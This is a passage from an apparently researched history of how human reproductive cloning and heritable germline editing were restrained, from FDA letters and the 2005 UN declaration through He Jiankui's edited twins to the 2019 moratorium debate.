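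This amounted to a ban on reproductive cloning, although FDLI Update (2004), a food and drug law journal, pointed out that the FDA had never formally set out its legal basis for one. The agency wrote to researchers again in March 2001, told Congress the same thing that month, and stopped work at a would-be cloner's laboratory in West Virginia. The New Atlantis (2015) therefore understates the FDA's response when it objects that the letter went only to review boards and led to no further action. A more serious weakness is that the FDA objected only on safety grounds, so if cloning became safe, it would need another reason to object.

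The only binding treaty against cloning human beings is a protocol that the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, added to its Oviedo Convention on biomedicine in 1998. It binds only the states that ratify it. According to *Human Cloning Regulation in Europe*, a briefing from the ACLJ, an American legal campaign group, the protocol took effect on 1 March 2001, after five states had ratified it.

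National laws on cloning vary widely. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed 30 countries and found no two with identical rules. Australia and Canada prohibited both reproductive and research cloning, while Belgium prohibited reproductive cloning but permitted research cloning. China had only ministerial regulations at the time, but since March 2021 implanting a cloned human embryo has been a crime there, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

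In much of the world no statute forbids reproductive cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated count by a group that favours bans, lists about 46 countries with formal prohibitions, less than a quarter of the world's countries. The United States is the most important country without a national ban. Seventeen American states clearly prohibited reproductive cloning when The New Atlantis' *Appendix* listed their laws in 2015. The other 33, including Florida, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania, did not. Minnesota had a law that might well forbid cloning an embryo for research but did not forbid cloning a child. Anyone trying to clone a child in those 33 states would have had to deal with the FDA, and Greely thought in 2015 that someone might be able to go ahead after beating the agency in court.

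### Why the United Nations produced only a declaration

On 7 August 2001, several researchers told a meeting at the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone people. The same month, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. They proposed to ban only reproductive cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning, the United Nations, and Beyond* (2003) explains that the two countries saw no prospect of agreement on a wider ban.

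Every government that spoke on the subject opposed cloned babies, but disagreement over research cloning made it hard to agree on a treaty. Costa Rica, the United States and more than forty other countries sponsored a resolution calling for a ban on research cloning as well. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others sponsored a rival resolution that let each state decide about research. Belgium's delegate later argued, according to a United Nations record of the 2004 debate, that the rival text did not stop any country from banning all cloning at home.

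The crucial vote came on 6 November 2003, when Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, an official chronology, lists how each country voted. Britain, France, Germany, China and Japan voted for delay, and the United States, Costa Rica and Italy voted against it. France and Germany had started the process themselves, but by then they presumably feared that it would end in a ban on research.

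The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for the next year, but delegates again avoided a vote on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration. They adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Assembly called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government could read this as a call to prohibit every kind of human cloning, or only the kinds it considered incompatible with human dignity. South Africa's delegate thought the ambiguity was deliberate.

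The United Nations (2005) press release on the vote gives each side's reasons. Supporters mostly objected to making a human embryo in order to destroy it. Nigeria's delegate said that advocates of research cloning would sacrifice one life to serve another, and Ethiopia's delegate wanted the money spent on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria instead. The declaration also contains a clause against exploiting women, who would have to supply the eggs. Some supporters had a narrower aim; Hungary, for example, voted in favour mainly to send a message against the birth of cloned people.

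The opponents expected research cloning to yield treatments, and they didn't think other governments should decide the matter for them. South Korea's delegate said the research would affirm human dignity by relieving pain. Britain blamed the failure to reach a treaty on the "intransigence" of states that would not let others permit research cloning under strict control, and Singapore complained that those states had hijacked the initiative. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration because so many states did not accept it.

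In Vienna in 1995, fifteen states wanted a stronger text against blinding lasers but accepted a weak one that everybody could sign. The advocates of a total cloning ban, by contrast, rejected a treaty that would have banned only cloned babies. This was reasonable from their point of view, since such a treaty would have implied that cloning embryos for research, which they considered the greater wrong, was acceptable. A majority backed their principle, but the research continued in the countries that wanted it.

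### People who claimed to have cloned a human

Richard Seed seems never to have begun trying to clone a human, according to Greely's *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), which also covers the better-known cloners who followed him. Two of them, the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a clone within two years. Antinori later claimed several pregnancies and predicted a birth in January 2003, but never announced one.

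Zavos kept trying for longer, and in 2006 he claimed to have transferred cloned embryos to several women, one of them aged 52, without a pregnancy. First Things' *Attempts at Reproductive Cloning Ongoing* (2006), a blog post by an opponent of cloning, gives good reason to doubt that they were embryos. An egg already contains what it needs for its first few divisions, so it can reach four cells even if its new nucleus does nothing. After Zavos made further claims in 2009, the biologist Azim Surani accused him of seeking publicity without doing proper animal experiments. Another biologist, Wolf Reik, thought these appeared to be the first documented attempts, according to First Things' *Sound and Ethical Fury Against Human Cloning Signifying Nothing* (2009).

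The most famous claim came from Clonaid, a company that the Raëlians, a religious movement, set up in 1997. The Raëlians believed that aliens had told them to clone people. A biochemist, Brigitte Boisselier, ran the company's laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped its work. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children.

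A laboratory could have tested the claim quickly by comparing Eve's DNA with that of the woman she was said to be cloned from. Clonaid refused, supposedly to protect the family's privacy, and hardly anyone outside the movement believes that Eve was a clone. FASEB's *Research Scientists Renew Condemnation of Efforts to Clone Babies* (2002), issued on the day of the announcement, urged severe sanctions against any scientist who helped. The federation, which had offered a voluntary moratorium five years earlier, was now asking for a legal ban.

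### Hwang Woo-suk's fraud and the first genuine stem cells

Meanwhile, biologists who wanted cloned human embryos for research were making little progress. They hoped to take stem cells, which can turn into any tissue, from an embryo cloned from a patient, because the patient's immune system should accept such cells. An embryo has to survive for five or six days before biologists can extract its stem cells, but the cloned embryos usually stopped developing after a few cell divisions.

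In March 2004 Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, reported in *Science* that he had derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The next year he reported 11 lines of stem cells from 185 eggs. South Korea put his face on a postage stamp. By December 2005 investigators had found the work fraudulent. The university dismissed him and he lost all his grants (Greely, 2019, *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*). In 2009 a court convicted him of embezzlement and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, later cut to 18 months. He has since partly restored his reputation by cloning animals.

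Hwang was never accused of trying to produce a cloned child, and the courts punished him for misconduct around his research rather than for cloning. His case is more relevant to whether human cloning was feasible. He had money, skilled staff and a large supply of human eggs, and he still could not get stem cells from a cloned embryo, so it is very unlikely that Clonaid or Zavos had done better in secret.

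Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon solved the problem. The team used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its cloning work, and obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007. In 2013 it reported stem cells from cloned human embryos, and other laboratories soon repeated the result. Adding caffeine to the culture medium was one of the changes that made the method work. Greely notes that Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy with these embryos, and as far as he could tell nobody else has either.

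In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding a few genes, and a year later he and an American team did the same with human cells. Like stem cells from cloned embryos, these induced stem cells match the patient, but making them takes no eggs and destroys no embryos. Most biologists who wanted matched cells no longer needed nuclear transfer. As a result, far fewer people had reason to become good at cloning human embryos. Induced stem cells were a substitute for research cloning, but they did not help anyone who wanted to have a child by cloning.

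### How dangerous cloning still is

Cloning has improved since Dolly, but not by much in large animals. *Cloned Pig Fetuses Have a High Placental Lysophosphatidylcholine Level* (November 2025) reports that 1 to 5% of cloned embryos reach full term and that 48 to 74.5% of newborn clones die. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* (2013) covers 18,649 cloned embryos transferred to 193 sows. The sows produced 318 piglets, of which 75 were stillborn and 100 died soon after birth. Some of the piglets had oversized tongues, deformed legs or cleft palates. Only 97 were healthy, about one for every 190 embryos. The pigs had been genetically engineered, which may account for part of the harm.

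Most of the damage begins when the egg resets the donor nucleus. If some genes keep the activity pattern of a skin or udder cell, the embryo may die at once or grow with a defective placenta. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2020) connects this incomplete resetting with "large offspring syndrome", in which the fetus grows abnormally. In pigs and cattle, about a quarter of pregnant surrogates develop a dangerous build-up of fluid, according to *Application of new biotechnologies for improvements in swine nutrition and pork production*, and 30 to 40% of cloned calves die before they are 150 days old.

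Drugs that loosen the packaging of DNA can help the egg reprogram the transferred nucleus. In one mouse experiment listed in *Strategies to Improve the Efficiency of Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2022), such a drug raised the birth rate from 1 in 297 transferred embryos to 11 in 170. But according to the review, most of the big gains have been in mice, with only a few reports in pigs, cattle, goats and monkeys.

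Monkeys are the best guide to what would happen in people. Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their team in China announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in January 2018. By Greely's count, about 80 embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births. Both surviving monkeys came from the cells of a fetus. The team also tried cells from adult monkeys, but the two infants born from these died soon after birth. The failure with adult cells matters because nearly everyone who might want a human clone wants a copy of somebody already born.

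In January 2024 Sun, Liu and their colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that a cloned rhesus monkey had lived for more than two years. They had made 113 embryos and transferred 11, and only he survived. Their new step was to replace the cells that would have formed his placenta with cells from an ordinary fertilised embryo. The same approach had raised the birth rate of cloned mice sixfold, according to *Cloned Pig Fetuses Have a High Placental Lysophosphatidylcholine Level*, so it may be the most promising route to safer cloning, though one monkey is too few to tell.

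If human cloning worked as well as the 2018 experiment did with fetal cells, each birth would take 40 embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. A woman usually produces 10 to 15 eggs in one round of hormone treatment, so even if every egg became an embryo, each child would need eggs from about three donors. In practice, many eggs would fail before becoming embryos, so the number of donors would be several times higher.

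### Why there is no confirmed cloned child

The most likely reason no human clone has come to light is that nobody has succeeded in making one. Most of the people who set out to clone a human wanted publicity, and they would have needed many egg donors and surrogates, any of whom might have talked. A secret clone is still possible. Greely's 2019 article names several academics who knew or had hints in 2018 that He Jiankui was editing embryos for pregnancy, and who disclosed nothing until the news came out. Parents who had copied a dead child would also have good reason to keep quiet.

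The lack of a cloned child until 2013 can be explained without appealing to law or conscience. The people who were willing to clone a child couldn't do it, and even the best laboratories struggled to keep a cloned human embryo growing for more than a few days. The lack is harder to explain from 2018, when the monkey paper showed that a human clone was probably within reach. Greely said in 2020 that he found it a mystery. He was surprised less that no baby had been born than that no one had announced plans for one, as Seed and Clonaid had done when the chances of success were far worse.

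Law can only partly explain why human reproductive cloning was given up, since most countries have no statute against it and Greely notes that the legal position had hardly changed since the wave of announcements around 2001. Professional norms probably matter more. Only a few teams can clone a primate, and their members depend on universities, funders and journals that would cut ties with them at once. People willing to defy those institutions and the scientists' moratorium, such as Zavos and Boisselier, have so far lacked the skill and been unable to hire researchers who have it, such as Mitalipov.

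He Jiankui's case counts against giving norms too much credit for the restraint on human cloning. In 2018 he started pregnancies with edited embryos, although scientists and ethicists disapproved of this as they did of cloning. He could begin with embryos from ordinary fertilisation, most of which had a fair chance of becoming a child, whereas a cloner would have had to explain a long series of miscarriages and dead newborns. If similar disapproval failed to stop the easier procedure, the difficulty and danger of cloning must explain much of why people have refrained from it. His three-year prison sentence, announced at the end of 2019, may since have deterred some people who would have tried either procedure.

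There is little direct evidence about demand for human reproductive cloning. Progress Educational Trust's *The case against human cloning* asserts that the public has always been opposed, but an unpopular technology can still find customers. If Zavos told the truth, several women let him try to clone a human. Companies clone dogs for grieving owners and horses for polo players, and Greely observes that they stay in business, though the market isn't large. He saw no reason why there should be fewer bereaved parents or vain billionaires than before. Most infertile couples, however, want a child related to both partners, and a clone is related to only one of them in the usual sense. They can already use IVF or donated eggs and sperm.

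Nuclear transfer may itself provide a better alternative to cloning. In September 2025 Mitalipov's group reported putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs, inducing the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes, and then fertilising them with sperm. About 9% of the 82 eggs developed for six days, all with abnormal chromosomes, so any clinical use is a long way off. But if the method ever works, a child born this way would have two genetic parents, and one of the few sympathetic reasons for wanting a clone would be gone.

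Danger and moral restraint overlap as explanations in this case. A team as good as Sun and Liu's could probably produce a cloned child if it accepted the deaths of enough others along the way. The danger stops such a team only because its members, or the people who could punish them, care about what would happen to the women and children. This moral restraint doesn't require a special rule about cloning, because ordinary medical ethics would forbid any new fertility treatment with results like these.

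The restraint on human cloning would face a harder test if some later version of the placenta method made cloning about as safe as IVF. That would remove the FDA's stated objection and meet the National Academies' panel's scientific condition for reopening the question. Governments would then have to decide whether they object to cloning children at all or only to the harm it does them, a decision most governments have never had to make.

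## Human germline engineering up to the first edited babies

Governments and scientific committees ruled out heritable changes to human genes in the 1980s and 1990s, when nobody could have made such changes safely. The rule held for about thirty years with little challenge. Then CRISPR gave biologists a cheap and fairly precise way to edit embryos, and in 2018 He Jiankui announced the first edited babies. Germline engineering is the only one of the three technologies that somebody has openly used in defiance of the restraint.

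### The American committee's refusal

The first American policy on the human germline was a single paragraph from the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which oversaw gene splicing in bacteria in the late 1970s and took on the review of human gene therapy in 1984. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021), a biologist, an ethicist and a lawyer from the committee's working group drafted the text on 1 April 1985, and the full committee approved a revised version on 3 May. The committee said it would "not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations", but would consider treatments that changed only a patient's somatic cells.

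The committee was under some pressure. In 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin had published a letter against germline engineering signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians, and several leading members of Congress wanted a new agency to regulate human genetics. According to Walters and colleagues, the working group hoped to create a "safe haven" for somatic gene therapy. The committee refused germline work, which nobody was ready to do, and this protected the somatic work that several laboratories were preparing to start. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan (1997) told the commission advising President Clinton on cloning that the committee had considered 149 gene therapy protocols by December 1996.

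The refusal applied only to researchers with NIH money, so a privately funded laboratory could ignore it. The words "at present" left room for the committee to change its mind, and it kept them even though the Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group, urged an outright ban. Even so, the paragraph stayed in place, substantively unchanged, until the NIH disbanded the committee in 2019.

### Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

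European governments rejected human germline engineering in a treaty, the Oviedo Convention, which opened for signature on 4 April 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. It also requires that the aim be "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants", a condition reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*.

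The prohibition depends on the "aim" of an intervention. Radiotherapy can damage a patient's sperm or eggs and so alter the genes of a later child, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention treats this as a permitted side effect. Researchers may also alter sperm and eggs in the laboratory, with approval, if nobody will use them to make a child. The drafters' "ultimate fear" was that somebody would produce people, or whole groups of people, with chosen characteristics, but Article 13 forbids much more than that, including changes meant only to spare a couple's children a fatal disease.

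The convention took effect in December 1999, and 31 states had ratified it by 14 November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Six more, including Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, had signed but not ratified it. Britain, Germany, Russia and the United States had not signed. Britain and Germany prohibit heritable editing through their own laws, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* points out, so the list of ratifications understates how much of Europe bans the practice. The Council of Europe re-examined Article 13 in 2022 and left it unchanged.

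### What the early restraint cost

For most of this period, scientists gave up almost nothing by leaving the human germline alone. Biologists could add genes to animal embryos, but the new DNA settled at random places in the chromosomes, where it might damage a working gene. Cook-Deegan recalls a consensus in the 1980s that nobody could do this safely in people. The procedure often failed and always risked producing malformed animals. He writes that a ban therefore seemed to sacrifice little and might reassure the public. Even then, some people objected that better methods might one day make germline changes useful to a few families.

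In 1995, Donald Rubinstein and his colleagues proposed one such use, which lawmakers had not expected. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a few dozen genes of their own, and a child gets all of them from the mother. If those genes are faulty, all her children are at risk of serious disease. The plan was to move the nucleus of such a woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, then fertilise that egg. The child would be related to both parents, but a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change would be heritable.

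Cook-Deegan thought the procedure was very likely a crime under German law, although the law did not appear to protect anyone from a particular harm in such a case. The American committee could simply have changed its policy. Few couples needed the procedure and nobody had yet shown that it was safe, so the burden of the rules was still small, but it fell on people the rule-makers had not had in mind.

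The years before 2012 are weak evidence of restraint, because nobody had a safe method of engineering the human germline. But the rule against it dates from those years, before anyone had a product to sell or patients to treat.

### How CRISPR edits an embryo

CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Editing an embryo takes three steps:

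1. **Guide.** The biologist makes a strand of RNA about 100 letters long. Up to 20 letters at one end match the stretch of DNA to be changed.
2. **Cut.** The guide leads a protein called Cas9 to the matching stretch. If a certain three-letter sequence lies next to it, Cas9 cuts through both strands of the DNA.
3. **Repair.** The cell mends the break. Usually it just joins the ends and adds or loses a few letters by mistake, which often disables the gene. Sometimes it copies the missing part from a similar piece of DNA, and the biologist can supply such a piece as a template.

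Disabling a gene is much easier than correcting one, because the cell's ordinary mistakes in repairing cut DNA can disable it. The biologist injects the guide and Cas9 into a newly fertilised egg and needs the edit to happen before the egg divides.

The guide may lead Cas9 to cut DNA in the wrong place if the sequence there closely resembles the target. In human cancer cells, Cas9 can still cut DNA that differs from the target by as many as five letters. An off-target cut in an unimportant stretch may do no harm, but one in a gene that suppresses tumours could cause cancer years later.

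Cas9 can also do serious damage when it cuts in the right place. The cell may lose hundreds or thousands of letters of DNA before it rejoins the cut ends, sometimes including part of a neighbouring gene. The usual test can miss these deletions. A laboratory copies a short stretch of DNA around the cut and reads the copies, but the copying starts from known sequences on either side. If the deletion has removed one of those sequences, that chromosome is not copied. The laboratory then reads only the other chromosome and may conclude that the embryo is healthy.

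The third hazard is mosaicism, in which a body contains both edited and unedited cells, or cells with several different edits. It arises when Cas9 keeps cutting after the egg has begun to divide. A clinic tests an embryo by removing a few cells, and in a mosaic embryo those cells may differ from the rest. This is especially a problem for anyone who hopes to edit many embryos and transfer only the good ones.

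### The first edited human embryos

All but one of these problems showed up clearly in the first published experiment, which Liang, Xu and colleagues (2015) described in *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes*. The team, in Guangzhou, used eggs that two sperm had fertilised, which IVF clinics discard because they cannot develop normally in the womb. The team targeted HBB, a gene whose faults cause the blood disease beta-thalassaemia. It supplied a template with six harmless changes, rather than one that corrected a fault, so that it could tell whether an embryo had copied the template.

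The team read the target gene in 54 embryos. Cas9 had cut it in 28 of them, and 4 of those 28 had copied the template. In another 7, the cells had copied part of a similar gene nearby, which could introduce a harmful mutation. Only about one embryo in 14 contained the intended change, and the edited embryos were mosaic. The team could not copy the target stretch in five further embryos, which could have been due to ordinary technical problems or a large deletion.

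The same guide had worked much better in a laboratory line of human cells. In those cells, 14 of 29 DNA sequences matched the template exactly, and the team found no cuts at the unintended sites it had considered most likely to be cut. In embryos, Cas9 cut two of those sites. The team also read the protein-coding DNA of six embryos and found two more unintended cuts, one at a site that differed from the guide by eight letters. Most of the genome does not code for protein, so Liang and colleagues thought they had probably undercounted the unintended cuts. They concluded that using CRISPR in patients might be premature.

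### From "do not edit" to conditions for trials

Rumours of such experiments had reached American scientists before the Guangzhou team published in April 2015. On 12 March, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three colleagues called on scientists not to modify human embryos even for research, as Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reported. They feared that a public outcry would hold back gene editing in somatic cells. Their reasoning was much the same as the American committee's in 1985. Lanphier and Urnov were open about their stake in somatic editing. All five worked on it, and Urnov was a senior scientist at a company developing it.

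A week later another group took a milder position. It had met in Napa, California, on 24 January, and included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, two organisers of the Asilomar meeting, and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. In *A Prudent Path Forward*, Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues (2015) asked scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt to make edited babies, even in countries where the law might allow it, while society discussed the matter. They wanted laboratory research to continue, because it was needed to judge the risks, and they asked for an international meeting. Doudna and two other authors had founded companies based on CRISPR, so both groups had commercial interests.

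After the Guangzhou experiment, *Urgency to rein in the gene-editing technology* (Zhang, 2015), a comment in the journal that had published the experiment, called on scientists, funders and governments to redefine the limits of such research. The scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted the international meeting in Washington that December. Its organising committee declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate (full statement in *On Human Gene Editing*, Issues in Science and Technology). Researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory if they did not use them to start a pregnancy.

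The committee did not call this a moratorium, but Greely later argued that it effectively was one. Experiments can show whether editing is safe, but the committee did not explain whose consensus the second condition required or how anyone would recognise it. Someone reading the condition strictly could therefore say that it would never be met, or ignore it if they were impatient to proceed.

In February 2017 the US National Academies issued a report that accepted trials of heritable editing in principle, under strict oversight, to prevent serious disease in families with no reasonable alternative. It described "broad participation and input by the public" as a particularly critical condition for approving trials, as quoted by Greely. This condition is much easier to meet than one requiring the public to agree. The risks of editing had not changed much in the fourteen months since the earlier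 document, but American scientific leaders had moved from opposing heritable editing for now to describing when they might accept it.

### The American budget clause

Congress had already blocked such trials in the United States. Representative Robert Aderholt of Alabama introduced a clause that became law in a spending act on 18 December 2015, two weeks after the Washington summit. The clause denied the FDA any money "to review or approve" trials involving embryos with an intentional heritable change (Cohen and Adashi, 2016, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*).

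On its own, barring the FDA from reviewing these applications might have let the trials go ahead. An application to test a new drug on people normally takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects, and the agency can hardly object to an application it is barred from reviewing. The 30 days never begin, however, because under the clause any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", as quoted by ERLC (2024), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention.

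The clause expires with the annual spending act, so Congress has to renew it each year. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, chairman of the House subcommittee responsible, left it out of his bill. Scientific American reported that supporters told Congress the change would only let the FDA review these applications as it does others. Aderholt replied that editing embryos had "too many unknowns". Bishop agreed to restore the clause after hearing from colleagues, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Nita Lowey, another Democrat, also accepted it but complained that it was a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each case. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* lists the clause again among the provisions for the 2027 fiscal year.

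This is formally a moratorium, since it expires every year, but Congress has never set a condition for ending it. Cook-Deegan observed in 1997 that people sometimes use "moratorium" for "a ban I don't want to call a ban", and the description fits. Walters and colleagues note that the clause also prevents American clinics from replacing faulty mitochondria, which was not its original target. The same thing had happened with the German law twenty years earlier.

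### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and offered them IVF with gene editing. His target was CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. People born with 32 DNA letters missing from both copies of this gene resist most strains of the virus. Since the aim was to disable the gene, he could rely on the cell's own error-prone DNA repair.

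The medical case for editing the babies' genes was poor. HIV specialists pointed out that clinics could already prevent a father from passing the virus to his child without gene editing, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. Editing offered the children at most some protection from infection later in life, which people can avoid with ordinary precautions. A family with a fatal inherited disease would have had a far better reason to take the risk.

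He Jiankui told the Associated Press that his team had edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 embryos in six attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins. The girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, were born in the autumn of 2018. A second woman was pregnant with a child due in 2019.

The data he presented suggested that the editing had only partly worked. Neither twin had the natural 32-letter deletion. Nana had one extra letter in one copy of CCR5 and four letters missing from the other. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so both changes would garble the rest of the gene and probably disable it. Lulu had lost 15 letters from one copy, which would remove five amino acids from the protein and leave the rest intact. Her other copy was normal, so HIV could probably still enter her cells. The team transferred her embryo anyway. It had tested only a few cells from each embryo, so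 it could not rule out mosaicism, and nobody had studied what these new versions of the gene do in a person.

All of this comes from his own account. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit asked for an independent check of the girls' DNA, but Greely wrote the following spring that there had been no reliable verification. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, important details of the procedures, the company ties and the official support behind the experiment are still unclear.

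Greely lists seven academics who knew of He Jiankui's work beforehand or had hints of it, at Stanford, Berkeley, Rice, Arizona State and the University of Massachusetts. All seven said they had advised him against it. Several suspected that he might go ahead anyway, and a few knew of a pregnancy months before the announcement. Matthew Porteus of Stanford, who was on the organising committee of the Hong Kong summit, said he had thought about telling someone but did not know whom to tell. Scientists also rely on discussing unpublished work in confidence, and anyone who reports a colleague may be sued or shunned. Greely thinks the seven should have spoken up, and is largely convinced that scientists should have a duty to report such work.

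In the end a journalist, Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review*, exposed the experiment. Regalado found documents about it in an online Chinese registry and published the story on 25 November 2018, two days before the summit opened. He Jiankui, who was due to speak there, released videos about the twins the same day. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that some of the organisers questioned him privately and then decided to let him speak. He spoke to about 400 participants and nearly 100 reporters and photographers, while more than a million people watched online. Baltimore, the committee's chairman, then went to the lectern and called the experiment irresponsible.

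More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars had already signed a joint statement condemning the work. He Jiankui lost his university post and his funding. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, according to *Human genome editing*, an article about preventing rogue experiments. Two embryologists who worked with him, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, were also convicted. One received two years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan, and the other a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. All three pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally. The court noted that none of them had a doctor's licence, so the verdict did not settle whether a licensed doctor would have committed the same crime.

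### The summit's "pathway" to trials

The committee in Hong Kong condemned the experiment but moved closer to allowing others. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) lists the experiment's faults: an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed plan, a failure to protect the patients, and secrecy. The committee repeated that any clinical use of germline editing was irresponsible for the time being, but said that progress since 2015 made it time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, meaning the steps from laboratory work to patients. The pathway would include standards for accuracy, tests of doctors' competence and enforceable rules of conduct.

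According to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, some scientists had hoped the committee would call for a worldwide moratorium, but it did not. Greely was more troubled that the committee had dropped the condition of broad societal consensus. He feared readers would conclude that the public could comment but scientists would decide. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School and a member of the committee, had encouraged that impression by speaking of universal agreement among scientists and clinicians.

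Baltimore and Lovell-Badge defend the change by arguing that such statements should be updated as science advances and attitudes shift. That is how a moratorium ought to work, and in 2015 the committee had promised to revisit the question regularly. But the progress the committee cited in 2018 was mostly technical, and it had no comparable evidence that society had come closer to agreement. The timing was also unfortunate, because a scientist had just ignored the conditions the committee was revising.

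### Did the norm fail?

Baltimore said at the summit that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Campaigners agreed, and their *Civil society statement to the organizers* (2018) said the 2015 declaration had been intended to reassure them that scientists could prevent this sort of thing. One small team had broken the rule with widely available tools, and none of the respected scientists who had an idea of what was coming had raised the alarm. The girls may pass on their altered genes, so a prison sentence cannot fully undo what the team did.

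Cook-Deegan had seen this weakness two decades earlier. He concluded from the history of American research moratoria that they "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". His example was Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who in 1980 put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. Cline had to resign as department chair and lost several grants. He was still notorious among molecular biologists more than fifteen years later, but other doctors went on to develop somatic gene therapy through the official review process.

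The argument that the norm worked rests on a similar sequence of events. He Jiankui expected to be hailed as a pioneer but lost his job and went to prison. Greely wanted He Jiankui's career ruined for a long time so that ambitious scientists would expect such an experiment to end their own careers. After a third summit in 2023, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts at heritable editing. If scientists had ignored or praised the experiment in 2018, some fertility clinics might well have begun to offer heritable editing.

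Baltimore and Lovell-Badge are themselves reluctant to credit the summit statements for the lack of an acknowledged repeat, and they admit that nobody can monitor the whole world. The lack of an acknowledged repeat is also weaker evidence that nobody has tried again than it seems, because He Jiankui wanted publicity, whereas anyone who tried now would have a strong reason to avoid it. The scientists' statements carried no penalties, but a Chinese court sentenced He to prison under a law about medical licences, so at least part of the deterrent effect came from the state.

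Which reading is right depends on the norm's purpose. If it was meant to ensure that no edited child was ever born, it failed. If it was meant to keep germline editing from becoming a medical practice after a first birth, it had not failed by the time of the verdict, though that was a test of only thirteen months. The second purpose seems closer to what most people feared, since the drafters of Article 13 worried about whole groups of engineered people, and the harm from three edited children falls mainly on the children themselves.

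## Heritable genome editing since 2019

Leading scientists disagreed about how to prevent similar experiments even before a court in Shenzhen tried He Jiankui. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries asked governments for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. Others, who condemned He's experiment just as firmly, wanted to specify the requirements for a proper trial. No country is known to have approved such a trial since. By 2026, however, entrepreneurs had founded several companies to edit embryos, and biologists had edited embryos with far less damage than He's method tends to cause.

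### A moratorium or a pathway

*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would let anyone start a pregnancy with edited eggs, sperm or embryos. Laboratory research on embryos and the editing of somatic cells would continue. When the period ended, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted other countries, examined the medical and ethical case openly, and established that its people broadly agreed. Governments would make the commitment voluntarily, without a treaty.

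The signatories included Paul Berg, who had led the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who developed CRISPR editing with Jennifer Doudna. They thought very few couples needed heritable editing to have a healthy child. They also wanted governments to make a public commitment, because scientists' statements in 2015 had not stopped He Jiankui.

Doudna didn't sign the call for a moratorium. She told reporters that she preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium had no clear length and no route to responsible use. That was a little unfair, since the proposal included a suggested length and three conditions for what came next. In *After the Storm*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daley, Lovell-Badge and Steffann (2019) also favoured a pathway to trials. Opponents of a moratorium argued that it would not restrain people like He, who had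 already ignored his colleagues, and that it might be hard to lift, whereas published standards would at least give regulators something to check a proposal against.

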